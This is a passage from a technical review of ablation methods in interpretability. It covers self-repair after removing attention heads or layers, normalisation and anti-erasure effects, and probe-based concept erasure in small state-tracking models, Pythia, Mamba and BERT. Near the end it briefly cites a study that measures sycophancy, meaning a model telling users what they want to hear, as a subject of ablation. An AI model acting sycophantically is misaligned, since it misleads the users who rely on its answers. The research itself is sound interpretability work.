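When one layer produces the answer and another takes over after an ablation, McGrath and colleagues suggest using actual causality, the study of what caused a particular outcome, to decide which layer is responsible. In its standard example, Suzy and Billy both throw rocks at a bottle, and Suzy's rock arrives first and breaks it. Without her throw, Billy's rock would have broken the bottle anyway. Her throw is still the cause, because if we hold fixed the fact that Billy's rock never hit, the bottle would not have broken without her throw.

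Vaidyanathan, Urbaniak and colleagues (2026), in *Slaying the Hydra*, apply the same idea to language models. They ablate some components and pin some later ones at their values from the intact run, so that the pinned components cannot compensate. Because they rarely know in advance which components to pin, they average over many choices. On the indirect object task in GPT-2, ordinary ablation gave the backup heads a score of 0.74 and the name movers 0.14. With pinning, the name movers scored 1.16 and the backup heads 0.60.

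Pinning is less suitable when the compensation comes from erasure. Suppose a layer adds 1.0 to a logit and a later MLP layer responds by subtracting 0.7, for a net contribution of 0.3. If the experimenter pins the MLP layer and ablates the first layer, the MLP layer still subtracts 0.7, even though the contribution it was offsetting is gone. The logit then falls by 1.0, more than three times the first layer's net contribution. A researcher needs to know whether the later component took over the first layer's role or only stopped erasing its output before deciding which score to trust.

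### Explanations that don't depend on dropout

Wang and colleagues guessed that backup heads result from dropout. That can't be the whole explanation, because McGrath and colleagues found repair in a model trained with neither dropout nor the related technique of randomly skipping layers. Dropout might still increase repair in models that do use it. But the evidence so far suggests that dropout reduces the correction between neighbouring layers. Of seven model families, only GPT-2 and Phi lack this correction, and Patrawala and colleagues suspect that dropout in these models is the reason, though two exceptions are too few to settle this.

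The Hydra effect is puzzling in a model trained without dropout, because it protects against damage that never occurs in normal use. McGrath and colleagues suggest that the benefit may come during training. If training updates occasionally broke a component, a model with backups would lose less performance. They call this natural dropout and present it as conjecture. They also mention an explanation proposed by others, superposition, in which a layer stores more features than it has dimensions by letting their directions overlap.

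Rushing and Nanda discuss the iterative inference hypothesis, under which the residual stream holds an estimate of the answer and each layer tends to reduce the remaining error. If one layer fails to add "baseball", a later layer with the same ability corrects the error, even though no component exists as a backup. They also warn that some apparent repair may be a side effect of unnatural activations. For example, when an ablation shrinks the residual stream, the final normalisation can raise the remaining logits.

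The structure of text may explain why several components learn the same thing. In *Hierarchical Latent Structures in Data Generation Process Unify Mechanistic Phenomena across Scale*, Rohweder, Dutta and Gurevych (2026) consider text in which a hidden variable, such as a topic, influences several separate passages. The model can estimate the variable from each passage, and they argue that training leads different components to specialise in different estimates. If these estimates have diminishing returns, losing one has little effect. For example, either of two estimates alone might raise the right token's logit by 2.0, and both together by 2.8, so losing one would lower the logit by only 0.8.

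To test this, Rohweder and colleagues trained small transformers on artificial sequences with and without a shared hidden variable. Ablating single heads produced clear compensation only when the variable was present. Ablating whole layers, as McGrath and colleagues did, gave weaker evidence, which was not statistically significant after correction for the number of tests. Among larger models, one trained on an artificial grammar with nested structure compensated more than OLMo-1B, which was trained on natural text. A model trained on sequences where each token depended only on the few before it did not compensate.

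Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, question whether anything takes over after an ablation. They argue that the compensating components already oppose the ablated one in the intact model, and that ablation releases this opposition. This can't be distinguished from a backup that switches on by a single ablation. In McGrath and colleagues' toy model, the output is x plus a backup term, which is 0 when x equals the input u, and u otherwise. A term that always equals u − x gives the same outputs at x = u and x = 0, but it has no switch and opposes x in proportion. The two models differ between those values. At x = u/2, for example, the first gives an output of 1.5u and the second gives u.

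Ahmad and colleagues therefore tested intermediate values in four models that judged whether statements were true or false. In each model, one or two neurons accounted for a little over half of the effect on the verdict. The statements came from Known-Facts, a set of 1,209 facts. McGrath and colleagues report the same number of prompts, so the two experiments may have used the same facts.

For each pair of matching true and false statements, Ahmad and colleagues set these neurons to values between their normal activations on the two statements, and in some runs to values outside that range. Suppose a neuron's activation is 5 for the true statement and 1 for the false one. Setting it to 3 removes the information about truth, and setting it to 1 on the true statement reverses it. Zero ablation would set it to 0, past the false statement's value, and so exaggerate the reversal rather than only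 remove the information.

They then measured how much 81 later units, such as neurons, contributed to the verdict. The contributions of 68 units changed reliably and roughly in proportion to the setting, and 52 of these opposed the main neurons. Straight lines fitted to the contributions at three settings also predicted those at two others fairly well. We would expect these results if the opposition is always present. But the experiment covered only one task, and the researchers selected units whose outputs promote or suppress words for truth and falsehood. The result fits the late MLP layers in McGrath and colleagues' model well, since those were already lowering the leading token's score. It is less clear whether attention layer 20 was responding in proportion or switching on, because nobody has tested it at intermediate values.

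### From whole layers to concept directions

McGrath and colleagues ablated whole layers, so their result does not show what happens when someone deletes a single concept direction. An attention layer writes many things at once, and replacing all of them is a much larger change than deleting one direction. Deleting one direction could therefore provoke less repair, as McDougall and colleagues' result for the "Mary" direction in GPT-2 suggests.

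The ablation also changed only the last position of the prompt. What the model had already computed about Honus Wagner remained at the positions of his name, where layer 20 could still retrieve it. The replacement outputs came from other factual prompts, so they may have kept the information that a fact was needed and removed only which fact it was. Both conditions make it easier for a later layer to supply the answer.

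The least certain point is what layer 20 restored. McGrath and colleagues measured only one token's logit, and could not tell whether layer 20 also replaced other features that layer 18 normally provides. The remaining attention layers hardly changed, which could mean that layer 20 supplied those features or that the remaining layers did not need them. The researchers propose ablating several layers at once to find out, and list whether features show a Hydra effect as an open question.

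A probe could help to show whether layer 20 recomputes a missing feature or only repairs the logit. A good target would be something that layer 18 writes without directly affecting the answer, perhaps Wagner's nationality. The sport itself would be a worse target, because if layer 20 raises the logit of "baseball", the sport becomes readable from the residual stream whether or not anything else has returned. If the probe could read Wagner's nationality in the original run, failed to read it just before layer 20 in the ablated run, and succeeded again just after, layer 20 would have recomputed a missing feature as well as repairing the logit.

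## Repair of single attention heads on ordinary text

The indirect object task and the factual prompts are both narrow, and McGrath and colleagues removed whole layers, which is a drastic change. Later components might respond differently when a single head is removed on ordinary text. Rushing and Nanda tested this and found repair across models of different families and sizes. The repair was usually partial, and it varied so much between tokens that the average is a poor guide to any one prediction. Some of it came from the final normalisation step rather than from other heads or neurons.

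### Measuring repair one head at a time

Rushing and Nanda used GPT-2 small, GPT-2 medium, Llama-7B and three models from the open Pythia family, with 160 million, 410 million and 1 billion parameters. Their text came from the Pile, the large mixed collection on which the Pythia models were trained. They ran most experiments on 1 million tokens for Pythia and GPT-2, and on fewer for Llama-7B.

For each token, they recorded the logit of the token that came next and each head's direct effect on that logit. They then replaced one head's output with its output on unrelated text from the Pile and measured the logit again to calculate self-repair. They shifted the logits to average zero over the vocabulary, since adding the same amount to every logit doesn't change the probabilities.

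Most heads have little direct effect on most tokens, so an average over all the text would be mostly noise. For their main comparison, Rushing and Nanda therefore kept only the 2 percent of tokens where each head's direct effect was largest. Their results describe heads only on those tokens, and don't cover heads that matter only because later layers use their output.

### Common, partial and uneven

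Many heads in the later layers showed repair in all of these models. In Pythia-1B, even heads in the last layer did. This is surprising because the attention and MLP parts of a Pythia layer take the same input, so no head or neuron comes after the last attention heads, and only the final normalisation can respond to their removal.

The heads within a layer differed too much for one figure per layer to be useful, and Rushing and Nanda reject any simple rule such as "late heads are repaired by 70 percent". They examined four heads in Pythia-410M more closely, using 5,000 tokens for each. Heads 22.11 and 20.6 showed repair on average, but the amount varied immensely between tokens. For heads 23.1 and 20.14, the change in the logit had no clear relation to the direct effect. Head 20.14 often had a large direct effect, so later computation may have repaired its loss almost completely.

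Sometimes the repair was larger than the loss. If a head adds 1.0 to the correct token's logit, and later computation adds an extra 1.3 when the head is removed, the ablation raises the logit by 0.3. A researcher who looked only at the ablation result would conclude that the head had been harming the prediction.

McGrath and colleagues had also found only a weak relation between direct effects and ablation effects. Rushing and Nanda suspected that the relation was weak because removing a whole layer was too large a change, but removing single heads gave the same result.

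This variation is a reason to look at individual tokens before accepting a null result. If an ablation lowers the correct logit by 0.5 on half of the tokens and raises it by 0.5 on the other half, the average effect is zero even though the logit changed on every token.

Partial repair is less of a problem for finding the most important heads in a circuit. A few heads usually matter far more than the rest, so a head that contributes 4.0 logits still stands out even if ablating it lowers the logit by only 1.2. Rushing and Nanda expect errors mainly among borderline heads and in narrow tasks where repair is complete.

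### Repair through normalisation

Before the model computes its logits, the final normalisation divides the residual stream by a number proportional to its norm. Removing a head usually reduces that norm, so the divisor shrinks and the remaining components contribute more to the logits.

Suppose that, before normalisation, the other components together contribute 45 to the correct token's logit and the head contributes 9. If the norm is 10, the logit is 54/10 = 5.4, and the head's direct effect is 0.9. Removing the head would lower the logit to 4.5 if the norm stayed at 10. But if the norm falls to 9, the logit is 45/9 = 5.0. The logit then falls by 0.4 instead of 0.9, although every other component's output is unchanged.

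Rushing and Nanda write this as

change in logit = (S/S′ − 1) × logit + (S/S′) × change in direct effect

where S is the norm before the ablation and S′ the norm after it. Here S/S′ is 10/9, so the first term is +0.6 and the second is −1.0, which gives the same loss of 0.4.

The norm tends to fall because components often write in similar directions. When a head strongly predicts the right word, other components probably do too, so its output lengthens the combined vector. A replacement from unrelated text is unlikely to align with the other components' outputs and restore that length.

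Rushing and Nanda measured how often ablating head 11.2 of Pythia-160M, a last-layer head, lowered the norm. On the tokens where the head had the largest direct effect, the norm fell in 90.66 percent of cases under resample ablation, 98.75 percent under mean ablation and 100 percent under zero ablation. For another head in the same layer, zero ablation could even raise the correct logit when the head had been contributing positively to it. They recommend either freezing the normalisation at its original value or avoiding zero ablation.

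They put the contribution of normalisation at about 30 percent, but describe this figure in one place as a share of the head's direct effect and in another as an upper estimate of the share of self-repair. The two shares can differ greatly. In the example above, normalisation restores 0.5, which is 56 percent of the direct effect but all of the repair. They calculated the share of the direct effect for each token, set negative values to 0 and values above 100 percent to 100, and averaged the results. Without these limits, a few extreme tokens dominated the average. They treat the figure as a sign that the mechanism matters, not as a precise measurement.

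How much normalisation appears to repair also depends on whether the researcher measures the correct token's logit or its lead over a rival token. Suppose the rival has a total of 40 before normalisation and the head contributes nothing to it. The correct token originally leads by 5.4 − 4.0 = 1.4. After the ablation it leads by 5.0 − 4.44 = 0.56, compared with 0.5 if the norm had stayed the same. Normalisation has therefore raised the correct token's logit by 0.5 but its lead by only 0.06. Dividing all logits by the same number can't change which token ranks first, so this kind of repair can't explain why a model still gives the right answer.

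Later work supports treating normalisation as separate from the response of other components. When Gong and colleagues froze the scale of every normalisation step in GPT-2 small, their method's ROC-AUC for separating backup heads from other heads rose from 0.941 to 0.983. The backups therefore can't be a product of rescaling.

Ahmad and colleagues reached a similar conclusion about true and false statements. They examined one compensating neuron in each of three models and calculated that rescaling could explain at most 4.5 percent of its response. In half of the cases they checked, rescaling would have changed the response in the opposite direction. In Gemma-2-9B, for example, a neuron's contribution to the verdict on true statements went from −1.42 to +0.47 when they reversed the main neurons' signal. Rescaling multiplies by a positive number, so it can't change the sign of a contribution.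 These results are consistent with the 30 percent, because Ahmad and colleagues measured the response of single neurons, not the whole logit.

### Neurons that cancel a head's output

The other mechanism that Rushing and Nanda describe is anti-erasure, the release of an existing cancellation. McGrath and colleagues had found this behaviour in whole MLP layers, and Rushing and Nanda looked for the neurons responsible.

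One of their examples is head 10.11 in Pythia-160M, which comes just before the last MLP layer. They selected the 2 percent of tokens on which that layer repaired the most and, for each one, picked the neuron that contributed most to the repair. Before the ablation, these neurons usually lowered the correct token's logit, and afterward they lowered it less. The layer as a whole nearly always raised that logit, so measuring only its total output would not have shown that some of its neurons were lowering it.

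Large contributions to repair were concentrated in a few neurons. The last MLP layer of Llama-7B has 11,008 neurons, yet the neuron that compensated most on each token made up for 10 percent of head 30.8's direct effect in over 40 percent of cases. Some of this concentration comes from the method, because the largest of thousands of changes on a token will sometimes be large by chance.

The rest of the layer also changes. Rushing and Nanda estimate that about 60 percent of its neurons barely change, while the others change by small amounts that largely cancel out. In Pythia-410M, the top 1,000 of 4,096 neurons accounted for only about half of the total absolute change. In Llama-7B, only the top repairing neuron typically lowered the correct token's logit in the intact model, so the other leading repairing neurons were mostly not undoing a cancellation.

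The neurons that carry out the repair also change from prompt to prompt, although the same ones often act repeatedly within a single prompt. For head 10.11 in Pythia-160M, no neuron was among the ten strongest repairers on more than 16 percent of the tokens with the most repair. A researcher who identifies the repairing neurons on one set of prompts and freezes them on another may therefore miss most of the repair.

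### The iterative inference hypothesis

Normalisation and anti-erasure explain how the logit recovers, but not why several heads could perform the same function. To explain this, Rushing and Nanda draw on an older idea, the iterative inference hypothesis. According to this hypothesis, many components reduce the remaining error in the model's current estimate, instead of each carrying out one fixed step of a procedure.

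Suppose an early layer writes a signal that a name needs to be copied. The first head that can do this copies the name and writes a second signal that the copying is done, which keeps later heads from repeating it. If someone ablates that head, the first signal remains but the second is missing, so a later head copies the name instead.

The hypothesis therefore predicts that some heads should contribute less when their own output is already present. Rushing and Nanda tested this by adding a head's output to its own input. Head 21.1 in GPT-2 medium contributed less to the correct token as they added more of its output. But other heads contributed more, and some showed a mixture of both responses.

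The hypothesis also predicts that backup heads can perform the main heads' function in an intact model. The backup name movers copy names in some ordinary text. In the indirect object task, they also start copying names when they receive the same input as the main name movers, which is the residual stream before those heads write to it.

Some evidence also counts against the idea that models refine tasks over many layers. An induction head finds an earlier occurrence of the current token and copies what came next, relying on other heads that pass each token's identity to the following position. Rushing and Nanda had the impression that neither kind of head gets repaired. The S-inhibition heads are also hard to reconcile with the idea, because they are part of a circuit with several specialised steps, which is hard to repeat in every layer. Perhaps models refine some tasks over many layers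 and do others only once.

*Is One Layer Enough?* (2026) cites self-repair as support for iterative inference. This support is weak because normalisation and anti-erasure can also cause self-repair, and neither requires iterative inference. *Inner Loop Inference for Pretrained Transformers* (2026) tests the idea differently, by applying the same range of layers to a model's activations several times without retraining. Its results are consistent with layers that gradually refine a prediction.

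Ahmad and colleagues' results suggest a simpler mechanism for some backups. Of the ten later heads they could test in GPT-2 small on the indirect object task, seven responded in proportion to how much of the main signal was missing, and all seven pushed against that signal. This looks more like constant opposition than a head that activates only when copying is unfinished. But a "done" signal that grows with the amount already copied would produce the same proportional response, so it is hard to separate the two accounts with this experiment.

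### Larger and newer models

In *When Bigger Becomes Brittle*, Gupta, Kukreja and colleagues (2026) measured how repair changes with model size. On the indirect object task, they zeroed the heads that retrieve the correct name and divided the resulting repair into contributions from suppression heads, all other heads and MLP layers, and normalisation. In GPT-2 XL, removing ten retrieval heads led to 0.97 logits of repair. Suppression heads accounted for 0.32 and other components for 0.51, which leaves about 0.14 for normalisation. One would expect normalisation to contribute little when the score is a difference between two names.

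They then compared six Pythia models after removing a similar direct contribution from each. They also froze the responding heads at their original outputs to measure how much the heads' response had offset the removal. The table shows how far the correct name's lead fell, in logits, with negative numbers meaning that it grew.

| Pythia model | Direct contribution removed, nothing frozen | Loss, nothing frozen | Loss, backups frozen | Loss, backups and suppressors frozen |
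|---|---|---|---|---|
| 410M | 0.80 | −0.07 | 0.08 | 0.73 |
| 1B | 0.80 | −0.23 | −0.13 | 0.82 |
| 1.4B | 0.76 | −0.03 | 0.35 | 0.46 |
| 2.8B | 0.89 | 0.48 | 1.32 | 1.77 |
| 6.9B | 0.83 | 0.56 | 0.68 | 0.91 |
| 12B | 0.85 | 0.58 | 0.88 | 1.02 |

The three smaller models did slightly better after the ablation. In the two largest, about two thirds of the loss remained. A null result on this task would therefore be weak evidence about the ablated heads in a small model, while the same ablation in a large model would probably have shown an effect.

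Much of the difference comes from suppression. In the intact 410M model, the suppressing heads lower the correct name's lead by about 1.1 logits, compared with 0.2 in the 12B model, so the larger model has less suppression to release. Gupta and colleagues suggest that small models first overestimate the answer and then correct it, whereas large models build it up with less need for correction. Consistent with this, the lead in the four smaller models peaked before the last layer and then declined.

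The larger models still have backups, since freezing the backups made the loss worse at every size. In the 12B model, freezing them added 0.30 to the loss, even though attention heads outside the suppressing group had a net response of only 0.07. This may be because the response is spread over many heads whose effects partly cancel out. It took 34 heads to cover 90 percent of the helpful response in the 12B model, but only one in the 1B model.

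Repair can also occur when heads are only partly damaged. Gupta and colleagues stored the weights of ten retrieval heads in Pythia-410M at very low precision, using a deliberately crude rounding method. The heads kept working, but their direct contribution fell by 1.70 logits, while the correct name's lead fell by only 0.54.

Training can change the amount of repair. *Neuroplasticity and Corruption in Model Mechanisms* (2025) found that fine-tuning a model on the indirect object task steadily increased self-repair of head 9.9 until its behaviour abruptly changed. Ahmad and colleagues found the same compensating units in models before and after instruction tuning, the extra training that teaches a model to follow requests. The units restored more of the lost verdict before this training, for example 22 to 27 percent in Qwen2.5-7B compared with 9 to 10 percent afterwards. The two versions can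 therefore give different ablation results even if they use the same components.

### From a head to a direction

Normalisation can respond to the removal of a direction whenever the norm changes. Removing the component of h along v leaves a vector with length

|h′| = √(|h|² − (h·v)²)

so the vector can only get shorter. The change is usually small, though. If the coordinate along v is a tenth of the vector's length, deleting it shortens the vector by 0.5 percent. To get the fall from 10 to 9 in the earlier example, the coordinate would have to be about 44 percent of the length. If the edit is in a middle layer, the norm at the end also depends on what later layers add.

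The shortening depends only on the size of the deleted coordinate, not on the concept it carries, so deleting a random direction with an equally large coordinate is a good control for this effect. *Size-Matched Nulls Reveal What Block Ablation Measures in MambaVision* (2026) uses similar controls in an image model, comparing the removal of a block with other changes of the same size. The compensation in that model depended on what the block had computed, so size alone could not explain it. Rescaling also can't restore a deleted direction, because a coordinate of zero stays at zero. If a probe can read the concept again in a later layer, something other than rescaling must have written it back.

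Anti-erasure requires a later unit that responds to the deleted direction. A head writes along many directions at once, and the neuron that cancels its effect on a logit may respond to a direction other than the concept direction. Suppose the part of a head's output along the concept direction v adds 1.0 to the correct logit, and a later neuron subtracts 0.7 in response to another part of the same output. Removing the whole head lowers the logit by 0.3, but removing only the part along v lowers it by 1.0, because the neuron still receives its usual input and keeps subtracting.

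Ahmad and colleagues provide some evidence on which units respond. They compared the fixed direction along which each neuron writes with the directions that later units read. When they changed the neuron's activation, later units usually responded more strongly the more closely these directions matched (rank correlation 0.73 across 81 units). But the match predicted a unit's contribution in the intact model about equally well, so it may partly identify units that are generally important to the task. Changing one neuron's output also leaves in place anything that other components write along the same direction.

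Some cancellation affects every direction. *Closed Gates Leak* (2026) examines models with gated MLPs, in which one set of values controls how much of another passes through, and identifies an effect that shrinks each direction by 10 to 47 percent per layer. If five layers in a row each removed 20 percent of a coordinate and nothing added to it, only 33 percent would remain. Deleting the direction at the start would then remove only that third from what later layers receive, even though a probe at the start could read the concept at full strength. Patrawala and colleagues found a similar tendency in Llama 3.1 8B, where a typical layer opposed small changes along about 3,000 of 4,096 directions. Random directions should shrink in much the same way, so comparing the concept direction with them can show whether later layers respond to it in particular.

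## State-tracking models in which the probe recovers after ablation

Jiang deleted only the direction that a probe had found, rather than a whole head or layer, in small models that must track a single quantity. On two of the three tasks, the models performed almost as well as before. But a new probe trained on the edited activations predicted the quantity about as well as the first probe had, so the deletion had not removed it. Deleting every direction that a linear probe could use broke most of the models that the first deletion had barely affected.

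### Three tasks with a known answer inside

In the parity task, the model reads a string of zeros and ones and outputs at each position whether the number of ones so far is odd or even. In the permutation task, each token either swaps two of three objects or rotates all three, and the model outputs which of the six possible orders they are now in. In the bracket task, it outputs how many brackets are open, up to ten.

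Jiang trained five kinds of four-layer models on each task: a transformer, two recurrent networks (LSTM and GRU), and two state-space models (Mamba and Mamba-2). The recurrent networks read one token at a time and update an internal state. The state-space models also carry a state forward but update it in a simpler, mostly linear way. With four random seeds for each combination of model and task, this gave 60 trained models.

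The probe reads the same quantity that the model has to output. A model that solves parity must therefore have parity in its last layer, in a form its output step can use. If someone deletes a parity direction there and the answers stay correct, the test must have missed something. In most language model experiments, nobody knows in advance what the test should find.

### Refitting the probe

After deleting the probe's direction in the running model, Jiang trained a new probe at the same layer. In the first layer of the bracket transformer, probe accuracy was 1.000 both before and after the deletion. In the last layer of Mamba on parity, it went from 0.987 to 0.988. The new probe's accuracy was within 0.02 of the old one's in 58 of the 60 models. Both exceptions were Mamba models on parity, and only one differed by much.

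A probe that distinguishes more than two classes uses several directions, up to ten for 11 possible bracket depths. Deleting all of them together didn't stop a new probe from recovering either.

To compare tasks with different numbers of answers, Jiang divides the loss of accuracy by the most the model could lose:

relative drop = (original accuracy − accuracy after ablation) / (original accuracy − chance)

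If a parity model's accuracy falls from 99 to 60 percent and chance is 50 percent, the model has lost 39/49 of its above-chance accuracy, a relative drop of about 0.80. Deleting a single direction caused relative drops of 0 to 0.049 on parity and permutations, but close to a third on bracket depth. In both cases a probe could still recover the quantity after the deletion, so the drops don't support either of the usual conclusions, that the models need bracket depth and that they don't need parity.

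### One quantity stored twice

Jiang explains this with a two-dimensional example. Let y be 0 or 1, and suppose the model stores it twice, as h = (y, y). The probe happens to use the first coordinate, so its direction is (1, 0), and deleting that direction leaves (0, y). The original probe now outputs 0 for every input, while a new probe can read y perfectly from the second coordinate.

The effect on behaviour depends on which copy of y the rest of the model reads. If it reads the first, it now receives 0 every time and its accuracy falls to chance, but if it reads the second, its behaviour doesn't change. Since both models use y and y was still available to both after the ablation, the size of the drop in accuracy shows which copy the model reads, not what it would do without y.

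If deleting the concept direction causes a large drop in performance and deleting random directions does no harm, this is good evidence that later steps use this particular coordinate, but not that the task requires the concept.

The result in this example also depends on which probe the researcher happens to get. A probe with equal weights on both coordinates predicts y just as well, and its direction is about (0.71, 0.71). Deleting that direction removes both copies of y and leaves (0, 0). The difference between the two class averages points in the same direction. So two researchers with equally accurate probes could study the same model, and one could find a null result while the other erases y completely.

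*When Does Syntax Mediate Neural Language Model Performance?* (2022) addressed the same problem by training the probe with dropout, which discourages it from relying on one copy of the information. The dropout probes showed that question-answering models use their representations of syntax, which standard probes had not shown.

### Deleting every readable direction

Jiang's alternative to the single deletion is iterative nullspace projection, which Ravfogel, Elazar and colleagues (2020), in *Null It Out*, developed to remove information such as gender from word vectors. It works as follows:

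1. Train a linear classifier to predict the property from the activations.
2. Delete the part of every activation that the classifier uses.
3. Train a new classifier on what is left. It has to find directions at right angles to the earlier ones.
4. Repeat until a new classifier does no better than always guessing the most common class.
5. Combine the deletions into one matrix, which removes all the directions at once when it multiplies an activation.

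The nullspace in the name is the set of vectors that the classifier's weights map to zero. Step 2 moves each activation to the nearest point in that set, which is the smallest change that makes the classifier useless.

If h = (y, y) and the first probe's direction is (1, 0), the first round of the procedure leaves (0, y), the second leaves (0, 0), and a third classifier finds nothing. The procedure has removed y, but also the entire vector. Removing any two independent directions would do the same, so a drop in performance would not be evidence that the model relied on y in particular. Real activations have more dimensions, but the problem remains whenever the procedure deletes a large share of them. The remedy is to delete the same number of random directions as a control and compare the drops in performance.

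Ravfogel and colleagues used 35 rounds of projection to remove gender. *Better Hit the Nail on the Head than Beat around the Bush* (2022) reports that a single projection based on class averages hides the concept from linear classifiers about as well and disturbs the rest of the space less. *Improving Causal Interventions in Amnesic Probing with Mean Projection or LEACE* (2025) proposes using either this projection or LEACE, a closed-form erasure method, for behavioural tests like the one below.

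### Amnesic probing in BERT

*Amnesic Probing* (Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues, 2020) used the procedure to find out what the language model BERT relies on when it predicts a word from the words on both sides of it. The study erased six grammatical properties, one at a time, that a linear probe can read from BERT's last layer, and measured how often BERT still predicted the right word. Before any erasure, it did so about 94 percent of the time.

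| Property erased | Probe accuracy before erasure | Directions deleted | Word accuracy after erasure | Word accuracy after random deletion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grammatical relation to another word | 76.0 | 738 | 7.1 | 12.3 |
| Part of speech, fine categories | 89.5 | 585 | 12.3 | 56.5 |
| Part of speech, coarse categories | 92.3 | 264 | 61.9 | 89.7 |
| Type of named entity | 93.5 | 133 | 83.1 | 92.6 |
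| Start of a phrase | 85.1 | 36 | 94.2 | 93.8 |
| End of a phrase | 83.1 | 22 | 94.3 | 93.9 |

The result for coarse parts of speech is convincing because random deletion did far less damage. The result for grammatical relations is much weaker. Deleting 738 of the 768 dimensions in BERT's vectors leaves only 30, and random deletion was nearly as harmful. Elazar and colleagues still count this property as important for word prediction.

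They also checked whether the erasure had removed more than the property they had in mind. They gave the correct labels back to the model as extra input and retrained the output step. Word accuracy returned to 97.3 percent for coarse parts of speech, but only to 73.8 percent for grammatical relations. The second erasure had evidently taken other useful information with it. (The first figure exceeds 94 because the extra training and labels help by 3 to 4 points even without an erasure.)

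The null result came from phrase boundaries, whose erasure slightly improved word prediction. The probes had clearly found them, scoring above the accuracy of about 59 percent that comes from guessing the most common class. Elazar and colleagues suggest that BERT uses phrase boundaries in earlier layers and no longer needs them in its last layer.

Two changes to the experiment support a cautious reading of that null result. In the first version, BERT could see the word it was supposed to predict, so it needed little grammatical information. When Elazar and colleagues hid the word, erasing information about phrase starts and ends lowered performance by 0.8 and 1.5 points, compared with 0.3 and 0.4 for random deletion. These effects are small, but no longer zero or in the wrong direction. When they then moved the erasure to earlier layers, erasing phrase starts had the largest effect at layers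 5 and 7, and erasing phrase ends had the largest effect at layer 6.

A property erased from one layer sometimes reappeared in later ones. With the word visible, Elazar and colleagues erased coarse parts of speech from each of the first seven layers in turn and trained new probes on later layers, which lost only about 6 to 13 points of accuracy. After erasures in the second half of the network, the loss was 17 to 46 points.

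### Erasure in the state-tracking models

Jiang applied the same procedure to the small models, erasing at most 100 of their 128 dimensions. On parity and permutations, deleting one direction had lowered performance by at most 0.049. Erasure lowered it by between 0.78 and 0.98 in nine of the ten combinations of task and model type. Erasing random subspaces of the same size lowered it by at most 0.039.

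This reversal is not very surprising, given where Jiang made the deletion. On these two tasks, the quantity becomes fully readable only in the last layer, so Jiang deleted it there. Only the final normalisation and the output step come afterwards, and the output step is a linear readout. If no linear probe can recover parity, the output step normally can't either. We therefore learn little from the large drops about how the models work, but we do learn that the single-direction test can fail badly where the model must be using the quantity.

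Bracket depth is a better test because it is readable in the first, second or third layer, depending on the type of model, so later layers could in principle repair the damage. But the erasure had to delete most of the vector. In the transformer, erasing bracket depth reduced relative accuracy by 93.2 percent, while erasing a random subspace of the same size reduced it by 58.6 percent.

For this reason Jiang also compares models with fewer directions deleted, before random deletion starts to do much harm. The transformer then lost 87.8 percent, against 1.0 percent for the random control. The erasure was not yet complete, so a probe could still read something about depth, but the model clearly depended on the deleted directions, and its later layers did not make up for their loss.

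The same transformer also has redundancy among its attention heads. The four heads in its first layer attend to open brackets almost identically, with average scores between 0.221 and 0.222, so removing one might well have no effect. Jiang points out that directions weren't redundant in the same way, since deleting the right subspace was enough to break the model.

### A Mamba model that still solved parity

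The tenth combination was Mamba on parity. Its average loss after erasure was 46.4 percent, with a standard deviation of 39.6 over four seeds. In one of the four models, erasing 23 directions in the last layer brought the probe to chance, but the model still solved the task.

After the ablation, the model still gave parity as its answer, so the information must have reached the output. By the standards so far, this looks like a proper null result, because the behaviour survived and no new linear probe could read parity in the refit check.

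The deletion was in the last block, so no later block could have recomputed parity. The normalisation and the output step treat each position separately, so the model could not have fetched parity from another position either. The remaining explanations are a linear signal that the probes missed, or a nonlinear one that the normalisation made usable.

Dividing vectors by their length can make an erased concept linearly separable again. Suppose the erased vectors for even parity are (4, 3) and (4, −3), equally often, and the vector for odd parity is always (4, 0). Both classes have the same average, so a logistic regression trained on these vectors learns nothing about parity. Dividing each vector by its length gives (0.8, 0.6) and (0.8, −0.6) for even parity and (1, 0) for odd. A threshold of 0.9 on the first coordinate now separates the classes.

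It is not known whether this happened in Jiang's model. Training a linear probe after the normalisation, or a nonlinear one before it, would help to find out. Jiang defines erasure only for linear probes and leaves open the question of removing quantities that are stored nonlinearly. This one seed is a useful warning to researchers with a null result that passing the refit check doesn't guarantee the concept is gone.

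### Fine-tuned Pythia and Mamba

Jiang also fine-tuned two pretrained models on these tasks, Pythia-160M (a transformer with 12 layers) and Mamba-130M (24 layers). The procedure could delete up to 256 directions from their 768-dimensional activations. Erasure lowered relative accuracy by 0.71 in one model and 0.89 in the other, while erasing matched random subspaces lowered it by less than 0.03.

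These numbers need more caution than those from the small models, because the procedure reduced probe accuracy to chance in only 4 of 16 cases and results varied widely between seeds. Incomplete erasure matters less when performance falls, since the comparison with random subspaces still shows that the model relied on what was deleted. If performance had stayed the same in one of the other 12 cases, the remaining linear information would have been enough to explain it.

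*Gotta Catch them all* (2026), which examines several forms of sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear), builds the random control into its measure of necessity:

necessity = (KL_ablate − KL_random) / (KL_full − KL_random)

Each KL term measures how far an edit moves the model's next-token probabilities. The score is 0 if deleting the chosen directions moves them no more than deleting random ones, and 1 if it moves them as much as setting the whole layer to zero. For one form of sycophancy, the score was 0.008, although eight directions scored 0.98 on a test of sufficiency.

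The low necessity score is largely inconclusive. The edit changed only the last token, so later layers could still use information from the other positions, and a probe could still find some of the signal for every form of sycophancy outside the deleted subspace. The score is also measured against zeroing a whole layer, which destroys far more than sycophancy, so even completely removing the concept might score well below 1.

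### Where a concept is readable and where its loss hurts

Researchers often run an ablation at the layer where their probe works best. In Jiang's fine-tuned models, that layer was a poor guide to where deleting the probe's direction did the most damage. The table shows the relative drop on bracket depth, in percent, with layers counted from 0.

| Model | Most readable layer | Drop there | Most fragile layer | Drop there |
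|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-160M | 11 | 18.6 | 7 | 30.2 |
| Pythia-410M | 22 | 3.8 | 9 | 21.2 |
| Mamba-130M | 23 | 0.7 | 19 | 46.3 |

Deletion at Mamba's most readable layer had almost no effect, but deletion four layers earlier reduced accuracy by nearly half. Testing only the most readable layer would have missed that drop. The standard deviations at the fragile layers are about 19 to 23 points, so the exact positions and sizes of the drops are uncertain.

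The mismatch is also limited to bracket depth. On parity and permutations, the state was easiest to read at the last layer of Pythia-160M, and ablation there also caused the largest drop. In Mamba, the drop at every layer on those tasks was less than three times the drop from removing a random direction. These drops come from removing a single direction, so they show where a model is sensitive to one coordinate, which may not be where it needs the quantity.

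A stronger intervention on BERT provides some support. When the word was masked, erasing information about coarse parts of speech hurt word prediction most around layer 3 and at layer 12, although probes could decode that information accurately only towards the end of the network.

### Checks on the direction, the layer and the vector

Mistakes in setting up the deletion can also produce a null result. Jiang describes three, all of which affected these experiments.

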